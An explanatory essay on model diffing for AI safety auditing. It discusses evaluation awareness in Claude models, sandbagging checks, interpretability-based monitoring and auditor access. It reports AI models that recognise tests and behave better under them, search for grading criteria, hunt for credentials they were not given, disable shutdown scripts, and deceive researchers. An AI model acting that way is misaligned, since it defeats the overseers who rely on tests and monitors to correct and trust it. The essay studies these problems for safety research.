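The 8–9 percent rate is the highest of 14 results, and picking the highest tends to exaggerate an effect. It also represents only eight or nine prompts, compared with about eleven for Sonnet 4. This gap is too small to show that Sonnet 4.5 was still better than Sonnet 4 on these honeypots once it stopped recognising them. The research sabotage test gives much stronger evidence of improvement, since Sonnet 4 misbehaved on over 40 percent of its prompts.

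The researchers also suppressed the directions during automated audits, in which another AI model makes up a situation and plays it out over several turns. In one audit, Sonnet 4.5 ran a mine whose runoff was poisoning villages downstream. It normally recognised the situation as a test and refused to take part. With the latent for fake or suspicious content suppressed, it described the patients at a local clinic and carried on maximising production. Suppressing the strongest directions had much larger effects than suppressing random latents, but no direction made the model's behaviour more concerning overall than that of Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

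### How much this says about the model

The experiments suggest that recognising tests accounted for part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour on some of them. The effect was absent on the financial crimes test and small on research sabotage. It was also weak in the model's ordinary behaviour. The researchers took ten answers from the earlier snapshot, which misbehaved often enough to study, for each of the 100 honeypots. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four latents predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

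The steered model's rate of misbehaviour doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. A direction might combine recognition of tests with something else, such as a concern for ethics, and subtracting it would remove both. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the latents are about good and bad behaviour, but can't rule it out.

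The results also don't show that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to deceive its testers. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading situations and did not pursue aims of its own. No latent for deception or secrecy stood out among those that changed, although Anthropic calls this evidence far from airtight. Recognising a test may simply make ethical principles more salient to the model, much as people drive more carefully when they see a police car. This could inflate its test scores even without any intent to deceive.

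The comparison also doesn't establish that training gave the model a new ability. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Sonnet 4.5 directly whether it was being tested, the model was not especially good at telling compared with earlier models. Anthropic therefore suspects that the model could already recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that further training made this recognition more prominent.

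Training did improve the model in other ways. When the researchers suppressed the same directions in the earlier snapshot, it misbehaved more than the final model, and on the honeypots it sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4. If the final model had behaved better only because it recognised tests, suppressing that recognition should have made the two snapshots behave more alike.

### The same check on Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

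Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two months later, includes a short section on unsupervised model diffing. The researchers again read the ten latents that had risen most on each test. A latent for narrative storytelling ranked second on the blackmail test and on a test about framing someone for a crime. Anthropic was unsure what this meant, but suggested that the model might increasingly treat such scenarios as stories with little at stake. That would be a milder version of the problem with Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic separately monitored latents for evaluation awareness and found no substantial rise.

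Suppressing evaluation awareness in Opus 4.5 modestly increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audits. Steering with random latents had a similar but weaker effect, so some of the increase probably came from steering itself. The UK AI Security Institute found that, when answering without reasoning, an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 12.7 percent of the institute's scenarios, compared with 26.5 percent for Sonnet 4.5. But when asked directly, the Opus snapshot was slightly better than Sonnet at distinguishing tests from real use. Mentioning tests less often is therefore poor evidence that a model recognises fewer of them.

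For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the researchers compared several post-training checkpoints in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports nothing particularly concerning, in contrast to the dramatic increase in evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. Many of the changes matched the aims of training. Latents for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests, as did latents for scepticism about the supernatural on sycophancy tests. Latents for science-fiction AIs became less active on tests of misaligned behaviour, possibly because the model associated these situations less strongly with fiction. One latent for spiritual and metaphysical content became more active on many different tests, which Anthropic does not explain.

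Despite the clean result, the researchers found unspoken awareness of being tested at very high rates in Opus 4.6 during the blackmail test. They detected it with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words. Suppressing the direction that represents being tested reduced the rate, but it stayed fairly high even though the model had almost stopped mentioning tests. The clean result and the high rates can both be true if the earliest checkpoint already recognised the blackmail test, since there would then have been little change to find.

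The oracle's figures are probably too high, though. It described 50 tokens from each answer, and an answer counted as aware if even one description mentioned a test. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2 percent of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag 64 percent of answers from a model with no awareness.

Anthropic also compared the scores of successive Opus 4.6 snapshots to look for sandbagging. A model that learned partway through training to hide a dangerous ability should get worse at some task. The researchers looked for tasks where an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile score was higher than a later one's 70th-percentile score, and found eight among about 200. Three were chemical, biological or nuclear tasks that the later snapshots often refused, and a version without safety training did well on all three. Two more tasks in that field had few refusals, and the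 researchers could not fully explain the drop in scores, though they thought it was harmless. This check would miss a model that sandbagged from the first snapshot onwards, and might miss one that sandbagged only slightly.

### From open-ended comparison to monitoring

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model announced in April 2026, includes a longer study of the model's internals but has no section on unsupervised diffing. The researchers instead monitored the model during reinforcement learning. They chose latents for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness, sampled training transcripts at intervals, and flagged any transcript in which one of these latents reached the top 1 percent of its usual range. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people read the worst ones.

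In one flagged transcript, a latent for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the computer for its grading criteria. In another, the model was supposed to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. A latent for guilt and shame was active while it planned this.

Monitoring can catch a fault that was there from the start, which a comparison cannot, but someone has to choose which concepts to monitor. The researchers found the latent for fake or suspicious content in Sonnet 4.5 by ranking every latent by how much it had changed, and a list written in advance might not have included it.

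The researchers compared Mythos Preview with its base model on one question, whether post-training had made reckless actions more likely. They took transcripts in which the model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misaligned action, and had both versions continue them. Post-training had most increased cheating on tasks and doing more than the user asked, while destructive actions and deception had become slightly less common. The base model's results are hard to interpret because it was continuing another model's text, which may already have hinted at misbehaviour.

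They then tried to trace these changes to particular latents and mostly failed. The effect of steering with a latent often changed during post-training, and the latents that rose or fell most were not clearly the ones that affected behaviour most. Searching the training data for telltale phrases or commands sometimes worked better, because it found examples that had directly rewarded the behaviour.

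An increase in a latent's activity can mislead, as an experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview shows. The model had searched a computer's memory for passwords and access tokens that nobody had given it. Weakening a latent for unsafe and risky code reduced the searching because the model didn't come up with the idea, but strengthening the latent also reduced it, because the model stopped and refused on safety grounds. An auditor who saw only that this latent had become more active during training couldn't tell whether the model had become more reckless or more careful.

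The researchers also looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, using a tool much like the natural language autoencoders in the hidden-objective audits. They found some sign of awareness in 7.6 percent of the model's turns in automated audits, and in most of these the model didn't mention a test. They found it in only seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company. This comparison keeps the model the same and changes the setting. It suggests that the tool rarely raises false alarms on ordinary work, although it might raise more in real situations with more at stake.

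Anthropic used the same monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the next model, reports that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview, although results from the auditing tool Petri suggested the opposite. The problem that diffing helped expose in Sonnet 4.5 was evidently still present several models later.

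### Whether a comparison has changed a release

Anthropic compared the internals of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 before releasing them, and it doesn't report delaying or altering any of these releases because of what it found. It kept Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, not because of diffing results.

The clearest practical effect is that, by the time of Opus 4.5, Anthropic had stopped using the blackmail test and similar tests as its main evidence about misaligned actions, because they produced so much evaluation awareness. The model's own remarks might have been enough to prompt that decision, but the steering experiments showed that awareness could also affect behaviour. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the study of Sonnet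 4.5 influenced his team's shift towards practical problems.

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short of its safety standard, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to launch it in October as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

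Testers can see all three faults in a model's behavior without comparing it with an earlier version. Comparing GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra might still help OpenAI find the training change responsible. A developer also has much more reason to cancel a release over a lie it has caught than over a latent whose activity has risen, since the latent might be harmless.

### Training until the tests pass

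A model may pass every safety test partly because its developer used those tests to choose it. A critic raised this objection to the system card for Claude Opus 4. Developers run the same tests on many snapshots, use the results to guide training, and stop when the scores are good enough, so the model they release will pass whether or not it is safe. It might have learned to behave well only in situations like the tests, or it might recognise the tests and behave well until release.

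Luck alone can have a large effect. Suppose a faulty snapshot has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the developer tests ten of them:

chance that at least one passes = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

This assumes that the snapshots pass or fail independently, which is unlikely if they come from the same training run. But retraining can make the problem worse than chance alone would, because it pushes the model towards whatever passes the tests.

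Anthropic staff who had worked on the assessment replied that they had not repeatedly retrained the model against a fixed set of alignment tests, and that much of their evidence came from testers who kept inventing new situations. If they had used one test heavily in training, they gave more weight to others. They admitted that they had not reserved any tests for a final check, and that training until the best testers can find nothing wrong would raise the same objection. They also said they had not offered the assessment as proof that the model was safe. They thought Opus 4 was safe to release mainly because it wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

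The team also replied that they had tested early snapshots and older models, and thought they would very probably have caught a deceptive model at some stage. This argument is reasonable if the ability to deceive develops gradually, but weaker if the model can already recognise tests early in post-training, as Anthropic later suspected of Sonnet 4.5.

Setting some tests aside until training is over would help, but only once. If the model fails a test, the developer will presumably try to fix the model, and that test will then influence training too.

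Comparing internals can partly solve this problem, because it can show how a score improved. In Sonnet 4.5, scores on alignment tests improved while the latent for fake or suspicious content became more active on the same tests, which was a reason to trust the scores less. The check stays useful only if developers don't also train against it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic never used latent activity directly as a training signal, but it did sometimes fix training problems that the monitoring had exposed. Each fix was sensible, but over many rounds such fixes could favour models whose remaining faults don't activate any of the monitored latents.

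## What regression testing and safety auditing each need

If an update mishandles refund requests, a product team can train the model on more of them and run the test again. A safety auditor has to be warier of this remedy, because the extra training may remove the fault only in situations that resemble the test. The two uses can share a tool and still differ on almost everything else:

| | Regression testing | Safety auditing |
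|---|---|---|
| Reference model | The version customers use now | A version without the fault, and ideally a harmlessly fine-tuned copy as a control |
| Prompts | A sample of customers' requests | Anything that might set off the behaviour, including prompts no customer has sent yet |
| Frequency that matters | Usually 1 percent or more | Possibly 1 in 100,000, or only after a trigger |
| Cost of a miss | Wrong answers until someone complains | Possibly severe harm that nobody traces to the model |
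| Cost of a false alarm | A delayed update | Weeks of investigation, or a good model held back |
| Access | Answers from both versions | Often logits, activations, weights, checkpoints and training data |
| What a finding triggers | A fix, a rewritten prompt or a return to the old version | Tests to confirm the behaviour, a search for its cause and a check of earlier versions |

The shop that sorts emails only wants the new version to do at least as well as its current one, but an auditor also cares about faults the two versions share.

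Customers also find many of the regressions that testing misses. OpenAI could see within days that its GPT-4o update had gone wrong, and it could restore the old version. But nobody is likely to report a backdoor that only an attacker knows how to trigger, and a developer can't recall model weights it has published.

The shop can resolve most false alarms by reading the emails involved, but an auditor may never be able to resolve one. In the sandbagging game, investigators still wrongly flagged every benign model after weeks of work.

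### Sampling for rare behaviour

If a behaviour appears on a share *p* of prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* samples is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model shows a behaviour on 1 in 100,000 prompts, an auditor who takes 1,000 samples has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. To have a 95 percent chance, the auditor needs roughly 3/*p* samples, where *p* is the rate of the behaviour, which comes to 300,000 here. If none of the 300,000 samples shows the behaviour, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

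| Rate of the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 samples | Clean samples needed to rule out this rate with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Almost certain | 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 300,000 |

A fault that affects 2 percent of customers' requests would appear about 20 times in 1,000 samples, so testers only have to decide whether those failures exceed the usual noise. A fault that affects 1 in 100,000 requests can still matter, because a service that answers 100 million requests a day would produce it about 1,000 times a day.

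Sampling 300,000 short chat answers costs $1,500, at 500 tokens each and $10 per million tokens. If the behaviour appears only in long agent tasks that use a million tokens each, the same number of samples costs $3 million.

The grader's mistakes also become a bigger problem. If it wrongly flags 1 answer in 1,000, a set of 300,000 answers with three real cases will also produce about 300 false alarms, and someone has to tell them apart.

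It takes even more samples to show that training caused the behaviour. Suppose the new version misbehaves three times in 300,000 answers and the old version never does in the same number. If the two rates were equal, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three cases came from the new version. With five cases, that chance falls to one in 32, but the auditor would need about 500,000 answers from each version to expect five. However, one confirmed case is usually enough reason to investigate.

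These figures apply only to the kind of prompts the auditor sampled. Suppose a model sabotages code belonging to one company, and 1 in 100,000 real requests involves that company. If none of the test prompts involve it, the auditor could collect 300 million clean answers without detecting the sabotage. The same problem arises if the model recognises tests and behaves differently during them.

Choosing the right prompts can help far more than adding samples. The GPT-4o model trained on 20 percent insecure code almost never misbehaved on standard questions, but sampling a dozen answers in a code template would have had about a 95 percent chance of exposing the problem.

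Amplifying the logit differences between the two models also reduces the number of samples needed. In Goodfire's experiment with lightly contaminated medical advice, a 95 percent chance of seeing a harmful reply required about 90 samples with amplification, compared with 30,000 without it. But finding no harmful replies in an amplified sample doesn't limit how often the unamplified model might produce them, because amplification may have missed the behaviour.

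### The argument for shared tools

Someone who thinks talk of AI catastrophe is overblown can still want to know what an update changed, as a hospital, a bank and a safety auditor all do. If each company builds its own comparison tools and keeps them private, they all pay for the same work. This is an argument for public funding of tools that serve both regression testing and safety auditing.

Everyday use would also improve the tools. Researchers have tested most auditing methods on planted faults, which are often easier to find than real ones. If product teams ran a tool on every release, it would soon have been tested on hundreds of real updates.

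In a December 2025 research agenda, Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly encourages researchers to build things that people outside their field will use in production, because whether people keep using a method is good feedback on whether it works. The team also expects that a group that keeps making current models safer will have done something valuable by the time much more powerful AI arrives, even if many of today's assumptions prove wrong. The agenda includes model diffing as a way to show safety researchers what their technique did to a model.

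At least one public programme already proposes comparing versions of an AI system. *AI Forge* (2026) sets out research challenges for a programme that DARPA, the US military research agency, runs with the National Science Foundation and a federal AI standards centre. One challenge is to keep a verifiable record of an AI system's history, and the suggested tools include behavioural "diff testing" between versions. Before deployment, a user should be able to find out what has changed since the last version and how the update has affected the risk.

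Shallow Review's *Model diffing*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 30 full-time researchers work on the subject. With so few people in the field, a small amount of funding could make a large difference.

The argument depends on the same tools really serving both uses, and the published results support this only in part:

| Result | Value for a product team | Value for a safety auditor |
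|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers (Kempf and colleagues) | Found extra tables and lists in a Gemini preview | Found harmful financial advice |
| Amplifying logit differences in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Showed a tendency to be blunt with users | Showed a tendency to treat scenarios as tests |
| Comparing scores of Claude Opus 4.6 snapshots | Found tasks on which the model had got worse | Checked for sandbagging |
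| Hourly checks of commercial models | Show when to rerun the tests | Show when an earlier audit may no longer apply |
| Counting negative flips | Shows which requests an update broke | Little, unless the test items concern safety |
| The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o | Little | Gave a sign of emergent misalignment |
| Searching weight changes for backdoor triggers | Little | Narrowed down possible triggers |

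Every result in the table that served both regression testing and safety auditing came from answers, scores or logits. Methods that use activations or weights have mostly served safety research, with a few exceptions, such as the weight comparison that correctly identified Qwen as the model that used emoji most. The case for shared funding is therefore strongest for output-based tools, which companies already have the most reason to build.

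Another danger is that everyday use would favour tools that find common changes. A ranking by frequency would put the harmful advice that Kempf and colleagues found far below the shorter answers, which might suit a product team. Shared tools would need to let an auditor sort the same findings by something other than frequency.

### The argument for funding what companies neglect

A company loses customers if an update breaks 2 percent of their requests, so it will pay to find the fault. It has much less reason to look for a fault on 1 in 100,000 requests, especially if the harm falls on someone who isn't a customer. People who make this argument conclude that public money should go to finding rare and hidden changes, and to letting outsiders look for them.

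DARPA describes its challenges as underfunded because they have no immediate commercial payoff. These challenges include estimating the risk of rare but catastrophic failures and building tests sensitive enough to detect a backdoor's effects even when nobody can find the poisoned data. NSF announced that a forum of universities, companies and government would fund and manage the projects, with a launch planned for summer 2026.

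A grant scheme from the UK AI Security Institute offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and asks for research that would not happen without the money. The institute also helped set up a larger international fund. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

In its interpretability agenda, the Alignment Project asked for agents that could find and diagnose strange behaviour inside a model. It also asked for ways of predicting, from a model's internals, which situations would make it behave badly. Such predictions would largely avoid the sampling problem, because auditors would not have to come across the right prompt by chance. As an alternative to steering, the Alignment Project proposed rewording test questions so that they activate a model's evaluation-awareness latents less.

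Schmidt Sciences' philanthropic programme, *AI Interpretability*, also funds some of this work. It focuses on deceptive behaviour, in which it includes sycophancy. Sycophancy can be a concern for both regression testing and safety auditing, since in GPT-4o it was both a product fault and a safety problem.

The second position is weaker where it assumes that companies neglect hidden faults altogether. Anthropic pays for its own audits, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business all helped fund the Alignment Project. Public grants might sometimes replace money a company would have spent anyway. Companies' own regression tests also don't help everyone, because a small business that buys access to a model may not be able to afford a good test suite, and a developer has little reason to publish its own test results.

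Independent checking is harder for companies to provide, however much they spend, because a developer that audits itself also decides what to publish. Public money is therefore best spent on giving outside auditors access to models. The next priority is better methods for detecting rare behaviour, since a company gains less from them than the public does.

### Whether looking inside has to prove its worth

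Neither argument settles which methods to fund. A third position is that reading and comparing the two models' answers is often enough, so researchers should first show that methods using the models' internals add something.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025, is the best-known defence of this position. The team, which had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks, recommended first trying simple methods such as prompting, steering or reading a model's written reasoning. It advised researchers to use more complicated methods only after those had failed, and to judge them by their results on a practical task.

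The team drew this lesson partly from its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. The researchers had measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations using few active latents, but later found it hard to tell how much an improvement on that measure mattered. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built from SAE latents to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they generally did not. SAEs were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

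One investigation needed only text. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that it would be shut down when it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything, it always complied.

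The study that rebuilt reasoning models from their base models ended up using internals, but it began with a simpler measure, the KL divergence between the two models at each token. The researchers noticed that the models differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", and that the base model could backtrack fairly well when given that word.

The results in earlier sections give a lot of support to the view that comparing models' text outputs is enough, without examining their internals. Kempf and colleagues' LLM-based method performed about as well as their SAE-based one, and three tools that only exchange text with the model did best in AuditBench's main comparison. For regression testing, this view is close to correct because customers receive only the answers. Internals might help the developer find out why an update failed, but the developer doesn't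 need them to detect the failure.

The objections mostly concern safety. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, argues that understanding matters most when a model's behaviour fits two explanations, for instance when it might be scheming. The post compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead a programmer in ways a proper debugger would correct at once. Someone who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

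A commenter replied that full understanding is probably unattainable, because a model absorbs so much detail about the world that no person could hold it all. Even a complete answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that might change the answer. According to the post, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding its author can think of. Pursuing full understanding is a reasonable long-term bet, but it gives an auditor little to use on the next release.

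*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how these methods are scored. Studying a model's internals takes extra computing and analysis, but reviewers compare the results with those of output-based methods, which don't require this extra work. Research then survives by winning the comparison, regardless of how much anyone learned from it. The complaint is fair for basic research but weaker for auditing tools, because an auditor with a limited budget has to care about cost.

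*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) argues for research with no immediate use. Venetian glassmakers had mastered spectacles by 1600, and a few years later Galileo pointed lenses of the same glass at the sky with no practical reason to do so. Bau considers helping people learn from AI a more important aim of interpretability than detecting deception. The disagreement with Google DeepMind is smaller than it looks, because the team also values exploration, though it advises most researchers to stop after about two weeks and look for a practical task that would confirm what they have found.

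For auditing, the most important choice is which tests to use when comparing internal methods with output-based ones. If the tests contain only faults that show up readily in answers, output-based methods will nearly always need fewer resources. If they contain only narrowly trained models, internal methods will look better than they are. Another commenter on Google DeepMind's post pointed out that writing the start of a model's answer for it can expose secrets today, but smarter models may learn to expect this. The commenter suggested teaching a model organism about the trick and then comparing the methods again. This would show whether AuditBench's most successful tools are likely to keep working.

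Barez and colleagues think behavioural safety measures, such as having testers attack a model, are unreliable when the model only pretends to be aligned. They also think it is unclear whether current methods for examining a model's internals are good enough for such cases.

Google DeepMind's main example of pragmatic work is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used the model's internals. In its post, the team stresses that the most effective steering direction came from a single pair of prompts, despite years of research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). But ranking SAE latents helped the auditors decide what to investigate, which fits the team's view that SAEs are mainly useful for discovery.

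An auditor can therefore start from the third position, which is to run output-based tests first and spend part of the budget on examining the model's internals when a fault may be too rare to sample or the model may detect that it is being tested.

### What an outside auditor would need

Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that working for a developer gives them access to leading models, their training data and a lot of computing power. They think Anthropic's auditing work succeeded partly because its researchers were among the first to study each new model's internals and had access to records of the model's reinforcement learning.

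After the Google DeepMind team studied Gemini, another group found that some versions of OpenAI's Codex occasionally resisted shutdown even when the prompt gave shutdown priority. The DeepMind team suspected that models trained heavily on code may treat the shutdown script as a puzzle to solve, but couldn't check this because the models were closed.

To use the methods in the earlier sections on a closed model, an outside auditor would need most of the following from its developer:

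- Checkpoints from before and after each training stage, in case the previous release already has the fault
- A harmlessly fine-tuned copy, to show which side effects any fine-tuning might have
- Logits and activations from both versions
- A way to search the training data, including the pretraining data, for the source of a hidden objective
- Permission to fine-tune the model, which can expose sandbagging
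- A version without safety training, to distinguish a lost ability from a refusal
- Proof that customers receive the model the auditor examined

Developers have good reasons to refuse some of these requests. Weights are valuable to thieves, training data may be confidential, and a version without safety training could do harm if it leaked. The developer could instead run the auditor's code on its own machines and return only the results, but the auditor would then have to trust that the developer used the right checkpoints. Signing models cryptographically and keeping them in secure registries, as DARPA has proposed, would help because an auditor could check that two results came from the same stored files.

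Public programmes can provide some of this access. The Alignment Project can give researchers cloud computing and API credits, though API credits usually buy only answers and perhaps a few log-probabilities. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its staff have priority access to leading models. AI Forge promises university researchers access to leading companies' models and computing power, and its value for model diffing will depend on whether that access includes earlier checkpoints and model internals.

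Without revealing any secret material, a developer could keep the old version available for several months after each update, give every version a fixed name, and return log-probabilities for more tokens. The shop could then test the new version before switching, and an outside auditor could compare the two versions without special permission.
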